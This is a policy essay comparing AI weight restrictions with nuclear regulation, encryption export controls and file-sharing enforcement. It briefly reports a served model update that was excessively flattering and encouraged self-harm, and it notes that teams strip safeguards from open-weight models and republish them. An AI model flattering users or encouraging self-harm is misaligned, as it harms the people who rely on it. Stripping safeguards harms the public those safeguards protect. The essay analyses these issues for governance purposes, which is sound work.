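# Can restrictions driven by public alarm bind AI models distributed as software and weights?

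## What would it take to restrict a technology that is a file?

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) models are rules about who may build, publish, host or use them. Most proposals concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and much of the worry is about their misuse for cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation of the public. People who draft such rules often start from industries that governments already police for safety, especially nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weak points of AI governance, describes this inspection regime as the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally.

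Unlike a reactor, which stays where it was built, a finished AI model is a file that can sit on one guarded server or on thousands of disks in dozens of countries. Lawmakers have faced this problem before with encryption software, shared music and downloadable gun designs.

### What a plant gives a regulator

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, regulates hazardous chemical sites. It applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present above set quantities. The operator must tell the authorities its name, the address, the substances, their quantity and physical form, and what lies nearby. For a new site, it must do so before construction or operation starts. Operators of sites above a higher quantity threshold must also submit a safety report.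 If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, Article 19 requires the member state to prohibit the use of the site or the part concerned.

The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counted 11,059 such sites in 2022. Authorities must inspect the higher-threshold sites every 12 months and the others every 36, unless they run their own programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. On average, they inspected 65% of the higher-threshold sites at least once a year and 86% of the others at least once every three years. Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states barred 67 sites from operating. In 2022, 21% of the emergency plans for the areas around the sites had gone untested for three years, a gap the Commission can measure because somebody keeps a list of the sites.

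Nuclear regulators supervise even more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and oversees the firms that use nuclear material or operate nuclear facilities, according to its *How We Regulate*. It has stationed resident inspectors at every plant since 1977, and its specialists carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, according to its *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. It may also demand immediate action from a licensee, up to a shutdown, according to an archived NRC fact sheet. Internationally, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The core of that work is bookkeeping, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper which mainly argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine safety, describes how inspectors quantify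 and track all the nuclear material in a state's territory and back up the accounts with seals, cameras and visits.

A plant has a fixed site, a scarce material and a licensed operator, so a regulator has something to inspect or close. A file that many people hold has no fixed site and is not scarce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares nuclear material with AI chips and model weights, notes that people can copy and distribute weights without the physical limits that govern fissile material. Shutting down one copy leaves the others running. The developer is the obvious operator while it alone has the file, but after that everyone running a copy is an operator, and no list of them exists.

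Inspection is a less clear-cut case. Outsiders can examine a published model more thoroughly than one its developer keeps private, but nobody can inspect every place it runs or every purpose it serves there. The model itself is also harder to judge than a centrifuge hall. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that an inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without matching the skill of the people who run them, whereas verifying what an AI system can do requires an inspector about as capable as the system's makers.

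### Weights, and who holds them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are a very long list of numbers, stored in a file that can reach terabytes for the largest models. Training adjusts the numbers until the model performs well, and the finished list holds what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

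Some developers keep that file on their own or rented servers and let customers send requests over the internet, through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other software can call. Customers receive answers but never the weights. This report calls these served models. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Many people loosely call them "open source", although most of their developers withhold the training code and data that another team would need to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for regulation because they are enough to run the model and to change it. Changing it usually means fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, which can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

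A served model is therefore much like a plant, because it runs at some address and a known company operates it and can switch it off. But it is still a file, and a thief could quickly turn it into something close to an open-weight model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping the most capable models off the download sites. It lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit how fast customers send requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

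Two OpenAI releases show the difference between serving a model and releasing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a served model, that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for every customer. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each holder would decide whether to install it. Hubs can delete a model from their own pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

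Licence terms are not enough to restrict how a model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. The claim is notable partly because it comes from joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. The irreversibility of release is a reason for care beforehand, but it does not settle the decision, because withholding a model also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot study it in full, hospitals and firms cannot run it on their own machines with their own data, and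 speakers of small languages cannot adapt it.

### The stages from chip to use

A rule can apply at any stage a model passes through, not just to the file itself, and different people control each stage.

| Stage | Who controls it | What a rule could demand | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, manufacturers, exporting states | Count, track or withhold chips | Influence on future training and on large-scale running of the model, none on the copies |
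| Training | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Reports, tests, filtering of the training data | Influence on the next model only |
| Release | The developer | A ban, a delay, access in steps | Nothing for this model |
| Hosting | Model hubs and cloud hosts | Removal of models, checks on customers | Control of the large sites, none over private copies |
| Deployment | Firms and people who build the model into a product or service | Duties attached to the product | Most of it, where the deployer has a name and an address |
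| Use | The individual user | Bans on harmful acts | The law stands, but no developer sees the use |

Chips are the part of AI development that most resembles the nuclear case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that they are countable, expensive to produce and made by a concentrated supply chain. However, they emit no radiation, so diversion is harder to detect. The resemblance ends once a model is trained. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of this literature, reports that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine controls on hardware. A country with few advanced chips cannot easily train a leading model, but it can download one once its weights are released.

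During training, a regulator deals with only a small number of firms, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Developers' choices at this stage can still have an effect after release, because users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although someone may still teach it.

A company controls every copy of a model only until it releases the weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, set out possible restrictions in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They include bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and mandatory staged release, in which access widens as the developer studies the effects. Z.AI voluntarily took a similar staged approach with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and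 colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. The NTIA also recorded the standard objection that the risks persist if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them too.

Once a model is released, a rule must reach an unknown number of people instead of one. Hubs and cloud hosts are still few and easy to identify, so a government can give them orders. There are many deployers, but a bank or a hospital that builds a model into its services is easy to find. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. A private user with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without any of these firms.

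### Three meanings of "bind"

People who disagree about whether a restriction can bind AI often mean different things by "bind". It can mean prevention, so that nobody outside the permitted group gets the model. It can mean delay, so that people get it later than they otherwise would. Or it can mean harm reduction, so that fewer people come to harm even though those who look for the model can still get it.

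When a hub deletes a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes, people can still get it if a single copy survives elsewhere. The deletion delays them a little, because they must search for another source. It may also greatly reduce harm, depending on who would have caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people would misuse the model and the deletion deters 900 of them. If each would have done about the same damage, the damage falls by 90%, although anyone persistent can still get the file. If nearly all of the damage would have come from one capable group among the other 100, the deletion achieves almost nothing.

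How much a leak matters depends on the kind of harm. Many separate offenders make synthetic sexual images of children, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. A restriction that deters only some of these offenders still reduces the harm. With biological weapons, one success among thousands of failures could be a catastrophe, so reducing the harm comes close to requiring complete prevention.

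The reduction in harm can also be temporary. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warn against assessing each group on its own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. The 900 people in the example are deterred only until someone makes the harmful version easy to find again.

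The delay gained by withholding a model also ends when another developer publishes an equally capable one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. A software company can repair flaws in that time if it knows where to look, while a vaccine programme would probably need longer.

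### What "alarm-driven" means

A restriction is alarm-driven when a government adopts it quickly after a frightening event or warning, often before anyone has worked out how to enforce it. The fear may or may not be justified. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

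Public alarm has produced lasting law before. *Major Accident Hazards*, on the legal blog legalblog.ie, traces the name of the Seveso rules to the Italian town where dioxin was accidentally released in 1976. The first directive dates from 1982, and the EU replaced it in 1996 and again in 2012. Lawmakers could take six years over the first version and rewrite it twice because the plants were still there to regulate each time. If a rule on releasing weights comes six years after a release, or even six weeks, copies are already in circulation and the rule can govern only later models.

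That timing pushes lawmakers to act quickly, which leads to mistakes, particularly about which models a rule should cover. The NTIA gave an example from the American debate of 2024. The official category for worrying models, "dual-use foundation models", started at 10 billion parameters. The open-weight models people were already using to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, were much smaller.

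## Did export controls stop strong encryption from spreading?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called the key, can read it. Governments long regarded it as a tool of war and espionage. The US State Department at first regulated encryption exports as "munitions", the legal category for weapons (Wolfe, 1998, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*). By 1991 a home computer could run strong encryption, and anyone with a network connection could send the program abroad. The United States still kept its main export controls until 2000.

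### How the control worked

A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed a licence, which the government could refuse. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. Companies could export weaker products much more easily. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, which describes the rules before September 1999, shows that they were aimed at secrecy in particular, since products that only proved who had sent a message faced lighter controls. Technical assistance with a controlled product also counted as an export.

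No US law limited the strength of encryption Americans used within the country. But a software company with customers around the world had to either maintain a separate, weaker version of its product for export or sell the weaker version to everyone.

Officials gave two main reasons for the controls. Intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign communications, and the police feared that wiretaps would become useless. *Encryption Export Tax*, a law review note, quotes an official warning about the spread of products "that do not allow for the immediate, lawful access" to criminals' messages. Louis Freeh, then FBI director, told the Senate in 1997 that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, terrorists and violent gangs plan their crimes with impunity.

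### What separates 40 bits from 128

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another, which is called a brute-force search. One bit allows two keys, two bits allow four, and *n* bits allow 2ⁿ. Each extra bit doubles the search because every shorter key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
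|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, halfway through. Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so going from 40 to 128 bits makes the search about 3 × 10²⁶ times longer. Faster computers can make up for a few of those 88 doublings, but not all of them.

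Attackers showed that short keys were weak while the limits were still in force. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the 40-bit encryption on a web session in eight days with about 120 workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

A long key adds almost no burden for the user. Some export products encrypted with a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, solely to satisfy the law. This left an attacker only 40 bits to find.

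### From PGP to the rules of 2000

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. The Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could obtain readable copies of messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such law passed. Others posted the program online, and it soon reached users abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, but even a conviction could not have recalled the copies already distributed.

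The controls also did not cover printed code. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs, but that a disk with the same code needed a licence. PGP's supporters used this distinction. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the software from them. Two lawsuits of the period, Bernstein and Junger, were about whether source code is protected speech.

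Meanwhile, the Clinton administration tried to offer encryption that the police could unlock. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with a secret 80-bit algorithm. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key built into every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The chip sent an extra block of data with each conversation, containing that conversation's key in a form the government could decrypt. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything unless this block passed a check.

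Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round the check in 1994. The check relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. On a prototype card built to the same standard, this took 42 minutes on average. The two parties could then use the government's strong algorithm, while investigators who intercepted the message would find a meaningless block. The delay made the method awkward for phone calls but tolerable for email. Blaze's finding damaged a scheme that already had few supporters, and few customers bought Clipper phones.

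The administration then tried to get a similar result through export policy. In late 1996 it moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products of any strength if the products included "key recovery", a way for an authorised third party to retrieve the key. According to the Federalist Society, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it. That concession was due to expire at the start of 1999, but by then the government was loosening the rules further.

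Bills to relax the controls passed through several committees of Congress in 1999 but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The administration announced its own new policy in September 1999 and published the rules on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining requirements as a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". The administration still regulated companies and their customers, but it had largely given up on keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands.

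### Evidence that the controls failed

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, gives the most detailed count of what foreigners could obtain. It identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, some of which were not American. IDEA, a Swiss algorithm with a 128-bit key, was in at least 54 products.

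Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted the products on sale without measuring how many people used them. Still, it shows that foreigners did not depend on the United States for strong encryption. The team that maintained the product database had also obtained some foreign products and judged them, on average, comparable in quality to American ones.

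Foreign firms built businesses on selling stronger encryption than American companies could export. Hoffman and colleagues reproduce a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies sold a program that passed web traffic from 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep using the American browsers.

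The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had reached a more cautious conclusion in 1996. As Hoffman and colleagues summarise it, the council's committee considered widespread use of encryption inevitable in the long run and thought the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended allowing exports of the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit algorithm, and gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them. The committee therefore expected controls to lose their effect over time but still saw some value in them.

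### Evidence that they had an effect

In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign (1999), a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed export controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. Campaigners had a reason to stress the damage, but the US government had reached a similar view. In 1996, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, reported that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. These companies dominated the world market, so their decisions determined what security most computer users got.

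Netscape, for example, offered a 128-bit edition of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit edition to everyone else. Downloading the 128-bit edition required a declaration of eligibility, and many Americans used the weaker one instead. In 1996, Lotus adopted a compromise for the international edition of its Notes software. It used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to learn 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only the other 40.

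It is harder to say how much the controls delayed default encryption, which works without the user choosing it. The share of pages that the Firefox browser loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until early 2017. Export rules cannot explain all of that delay, because the main limits had ended 17 years earlier. Website owners also had to buy certificates, and encryption placed an extra load on older servers. The controls probably held back default encryption during the 1990s, when companies were designing the first mass-market internet products, but nobody can observe how those products would have developed without the controls.

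The weak versions also outlasted the law. A browser and a secure website agree on an encryption method when they connect, and in 2015 many servers still accepted the export-grade methods of the 1990s. In March of that year, researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between browser and server altered the browser's request to ask for a 512-bit export key, and flawed browsers accepted the key although they had not requested it. Keys of this type must be far longer than the ones in the table to be secure, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. Factoring a 512-bit number took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public site.

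Logjam followed in May 2015 and exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. Most of the computation needed to break a 512-bit exchange depends on its prime number, and many servers used the same primes. After about a week of computation for one such prime, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular websites. US law had introduced the weakness to make foreigners easier to spy on, but it left Americans equally exposed.

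### Available to the determined, missing by default

Both sets of evidence can be true because they concern different people. Anyone who looked for strong encryption in the 1990s could get it by downloading PGP or buying one of the foreign products, while everyone else used the encryption that came with their software, which was often weak. The controls failed to prevent strong encryption from spreading but delayed it somewhat, mostly among people who never knew the controls existed.

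How well this result served the government depends on what it wanted. An intelligence agency that collects foreign traffic in bulk benefits when most of it is weakly protected, even if some users have PGP. The police had named terrorists and organised criminals as their concern, and those groups had the strongest reasons to seek out better tools. But criminals also rely on defaults. The US courts' wiretap report for 2000, the first to count encryption, recorded it in 22 of more than 1,100 wiretaps, and in those 22 cases it never stopped investigators from getting the contents. Strong encryption had been freely available for nine years, but the telephones that suspects used did not include it.

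### From the code to the provider

In the 2010s, large companies began to build end-to-end encryption into phones and messaging services by default. In an end-to-end system only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages or files even when a court orders it to. A government that objected could now give an order to the company that ran the service instead of trying to control copies of a program.

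The United Kingdom issued Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an order that requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data when it receives a lawful request. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that applies end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos, notes and other stored data. According to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*, a first demand in January 2025 included US customers. A court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* stated that the order would reach iCloud users anywhere in the world.

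In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting in Britain, saying it had never built a back door into its products and never would. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without the setting, Apple holds the keys to this data and can respond to legal requests. iMessage, FaceTime, stored passwords and health data kept their end-to-end encryption, and customers elsewhere kept the setting.

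Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describe what followed. Apple brought a claim in early 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. City AM says this order was limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

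For almost two years the government refused to say whether any order existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that one did, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. In response, a government spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not operate beyond the reach of the law. Officials had raised much the same fears in the 1990s.

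A single order to one company changed the protection available to millions of people within weeks, which the export controls could never do to PGP. But the change applied only in Britain, and American objections appear to have narrowed the order's reach. Someone in London can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it to iCloud. According to Martin, officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew such access existed. The wiretap figures from 2000 make that plausible for many offenders, but hardly for the most careful ones.

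### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption software of the 1990s fit on a floppy disk. The largest AI models are far bigger, but their size does little to stop people copying them, since a one-terabyte download takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Their size does rule out the printed book, because a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page and one byte per character. Readers would also learn little from those pages. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that programmers can read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot understand a model from its list of numbers.

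A more important difference is the hardware needed to run the software. PGP worked on any home computer, but the largest models need expensive specialised hardware, which many users rent. A government can still regulate the companies that rent it out, though not the people who run smaller models on their own machines. A model that customers use through its operator's servers resembles iCloud more than PGP, because one order to the operator affects every customer.

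Encryption and AI models also have different uses. Encryption mainly protects its user, so weakening it exposed ordinary people to thieves as well as to the police, and the FREAK flaw extended that exposure by 15 years. An AI model can help an attacker find a flaw in software or help a defender repair it. Restricting a model may prevent harm that no encryption program could cause, but it can also take a useful tool away from defenders. The EFF raised the concern about defenders in objecting to a 2026 US order on Anthropic's most capable models.

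AI models differ from encryption most in how others can reproduce them. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description of the algorithm, and people in dozens of countries did. Readers of a paper describing a leading AI model could not build one without the data, chips and money for training. A restriction on weights that haven't been released therefore has a better chance of working than the export controls had, but once the weights are released, they can spread as PGP did.

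Foreign AI developers may not face the same restrictions, an objection American software companies also raised about encryption in the 1990s. Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, far more than the number of developers that can train a leading AI model today. The few governments that oversee those AI developers could conceivably agree on restrictions, but the agreement would have to include China.

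## Did lawsuits and blocking reduce file sharing?

In June 1999, seven months before the United States relaxed its encryption controls, the program Napster made it easy to copy music from strangers over the internet. Record companies and film studios spent much of the next 15 years trying to stop such copying. They sued the makers of the software and then its users, pressed for new laws, and persuaded governments and courts to shut down or block websites. Economists could measure the effects of these actions better than those of the export controls, because each action affected some countries or users more than others.

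### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster's users kept songs on their own computers and copied them directly from one another, an arrangement called peer-to-peer. But Napster's servers held the index of who had which song, and every search went through it. The recording industry sued in December 1999. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that Napster was probably liable because it knew about infringing files and could have removed them from its index. The service closed that year.

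Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus replaced Napster and had no central index. Some users' computers held parts of the index for the others, so searches would still work if the company disappeared. In 2004 the same appeals court found the companies behind Grokster and Morpheus not liable, largely because they had no index to police. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2005. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is responsible for its users' resulting infringement, wherever the index is.

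According to EFF's *RIAA v. The People*, a history of the campaign written from the defendants' side, Kazaa, iMesh and BearShare responded by agreeing to filter out infringing files, and users soon moved to unfiltered programs. The search site Isohunt responded by promoting music whose owners allowed people to share it.

By then many users had moved to BitTorrent, which dates from 2001. Its design was a response less to court rulings than to a technical problem, which was that people on older networks had to queue for popular files. BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, and everyone downloading it passes on the pieces they already have, so a popular file arrives faster. A server called a tracker helps downloaders find others who have pieces, and a separate website lets them search for files. Neither has to store any music, and different people can run them. Later versions could work without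 a tracker.

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site founded in 2003, became the largest BitTorrent site by 2008. Police seized its servers in 2006 and a court convicted four of its operators in April 2009, but the site kept running. The BitTorrent software had no owner, so shutting down a company would not stop it. The remaining targets were search sites and users, and BitTorrent made users easier to catch because everyone who downloaded a file also distributed it.

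### Suing the users

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced in June 2003 that it would sue individual file sharers. Its investigators used the same software as the file sharers to search for RIAA members' songs, and recorded the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) of people offering them. Only an internet provider could match an address to a name. The RIAA at first demanded names from providers without going to a judge. After an appeals court stopped this in December 2003, it sued unnamed defendants and sought their names through the courts.

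The recording industry filed its first 261 suits against file sharers in September 2003. Within five years it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to the EFF. Most paid between $3,000 and $11,000 to settle. Jammie Thomas, the first to go to trial, faced damages of $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, although the judge later granted her a new trial. The industry could sue only a small fraction of file sharers. *Lesson Spurned?*, a study of how file sharers reacted, describes the main goal of the suits as educating the public and deterring the mass of users.

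Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues tracked 2,056 Kazaa users, without contacting them, from March 2003 to March 2004 for *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (2006). Most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, and most of the others cut theirs to about a third, according to passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). But a large selection of music remained available on the network, because a song can be downloaded as long as anyone still offers it.

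Other evidence from those months points to a fall. *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (Internet News) reported a telephone survey of 1,358 internet users in which the share who said they downloaded music dropped from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% after the suits began, though some respondents may have become less willing to admit it. A separate measurement of the programs people ran on their computers showed a fall of 59% for Grokster but only 15% for Kazaa over the year to November 2003. CNN Money (2003) reported that the number of files shared fell from 852 million in April to 655 million in June, but this is weaker evidence because the RIAA announced its plan to sue only in late June.

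Some users stopped sharing and others adapted. NetFamilyNews, citing the technology site CNET, reported that Kazaa shrank somewhat while a newer network, eDonkey, grew substantially. It also reported that many more people were downloading without sharing files, which hid them from the RIAA. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not rule out that part of the decline on Kazaa was such displacement, the movement of a restricted activity elsewhere. They did not measure whether people bought more music. In 2008, EFF described peer-to-peer downloading as more popular than ever.

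### Making users easier to identify

From 1 April 2009, Swedish law allowed a copyright owner with evidence against an IP address to ask a court to order the internet provider to identify the customer using it. Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 40% overnight.

Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, where the law had not changed, to separate the law's effect from seasonal and other trends. The law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. The effect then disappeared almost completely, which they attribute to weak enforcement. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), an earlier version of the study, explains how the threat faded. Several internet providers announced that they would destroy the records linking addresses to customers, and copyright owners brought only a handful of cases, all of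 which were delayed by appeals. Unlike the 2014 paper, the earlier version found that the gain in digital music sales outlasted the six months. The Pirate Bay's operators were also on trial that spring, which may have caused some of the initial fear.

In France, a public agency called Hadopi sent the warnings. Internet subscribers received two, and after a third offence within a year a judge could suspend their connection for up to a month. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) estimated that French sales on Apple's iTunes store were 22–25% higher than they would have been without the law. They used the trend in five other European countries to estimate what French sales would have been without it.

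The timing is odd for a law that works by punishing people. French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when the bill was in the news. The law took effect in October 2009, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and nobody had received a third by the end of the data in May 2011. If the law caused the increase, it did so through publicity. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) suggests the iPhone as another possible cause, and new iPhone owners would have had a new reason to use iTunes regardless of the law.

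Danaher and colleagues answered doubts of this kind by comparing genres. Sales rose by about 30% in rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, and by 7% in a group that included classical and jazz. However, only one country had the new law, so a cautious test has to measure how often a country without it would show a similar jump. The overall increase passed that test, but the estimate for rap and hip hop failed by a wide margin. The major record labels supplied the data, and their international trade body paid one of the researchers to present the results.

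The French law also covered only peer-to-peer sharing. A subscriber who downloaded from a website that stored the files received no warning. By the end of 2011, one such site, Megaupload, had visitors equal to about 11% of French internet users. No one knows how many of them used it to avoid the warnings.

### Closing a site or blocking it

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload and seized its servers. The site had let people upload files and share links to them, and it held 25 million gigabytes, much of it pirated film. Its popularity had varied from under 2% of internet users in the United States to 17% in Spain. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, reasoned that if the closure turned pirates into customers, film sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular. They found this pattern, and estimated that across 12 countries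 the studios' digital revenue was 6.5–8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been.

*Piracy and box office movie revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that the closure reduced box-office revenue on average, and that only films opening in a large number of theatres gained. A person who can no longer download a film at home may rent it online without going to a cinema, so the closure could increase online rentals without helping cinemas. The Swedish law had also failed to raise cinema ticket sales.

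Closing kino.to, a popular German streaming site, achieved much less. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries and found that users quickly switched to other pirate sites. A replacement called kinox.to appeared, and piracy picked up again within weeks, according to Business Insider's *This is what happens to levels of piracy when police shut down*. The market also split among more sites, which could make future enforcement harder, according to an earlier version of the study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*.

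*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) suggests why the two closures had such different results. Megaupload stored the films itself, so closing it also broke every link to them on other sites. Kino.to mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, and anyone could build another list of links.

Blocking leaves both the files and the links in place. A court orders internet providers to stop connecting their customers to a site's address. People can get round the block with a copy of the site at a new address or with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes them appear to be in another country. British courts ordered the six largest providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. For each round, Danaher and colleagues used the browsing records of a panel of British users to test whether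 the heaviest users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour most.

After the Pirate Bay was blocked, its users visited other BitTorrent sites and VPN services more, with no lasting increase in paid streaming. Poort and colleagues found that a similar block in the Netherlands also produced no lasting fall in piracy. After a round of blocks in 2013, use of paid streaming and VPNs rose, and visits fell to unblocked sites that stored files but not to unblocked BitTorrent sites. After another round in 2014, affected users visited even unblocked pirate sites less and increased their use of paid streaming by 7–12%.

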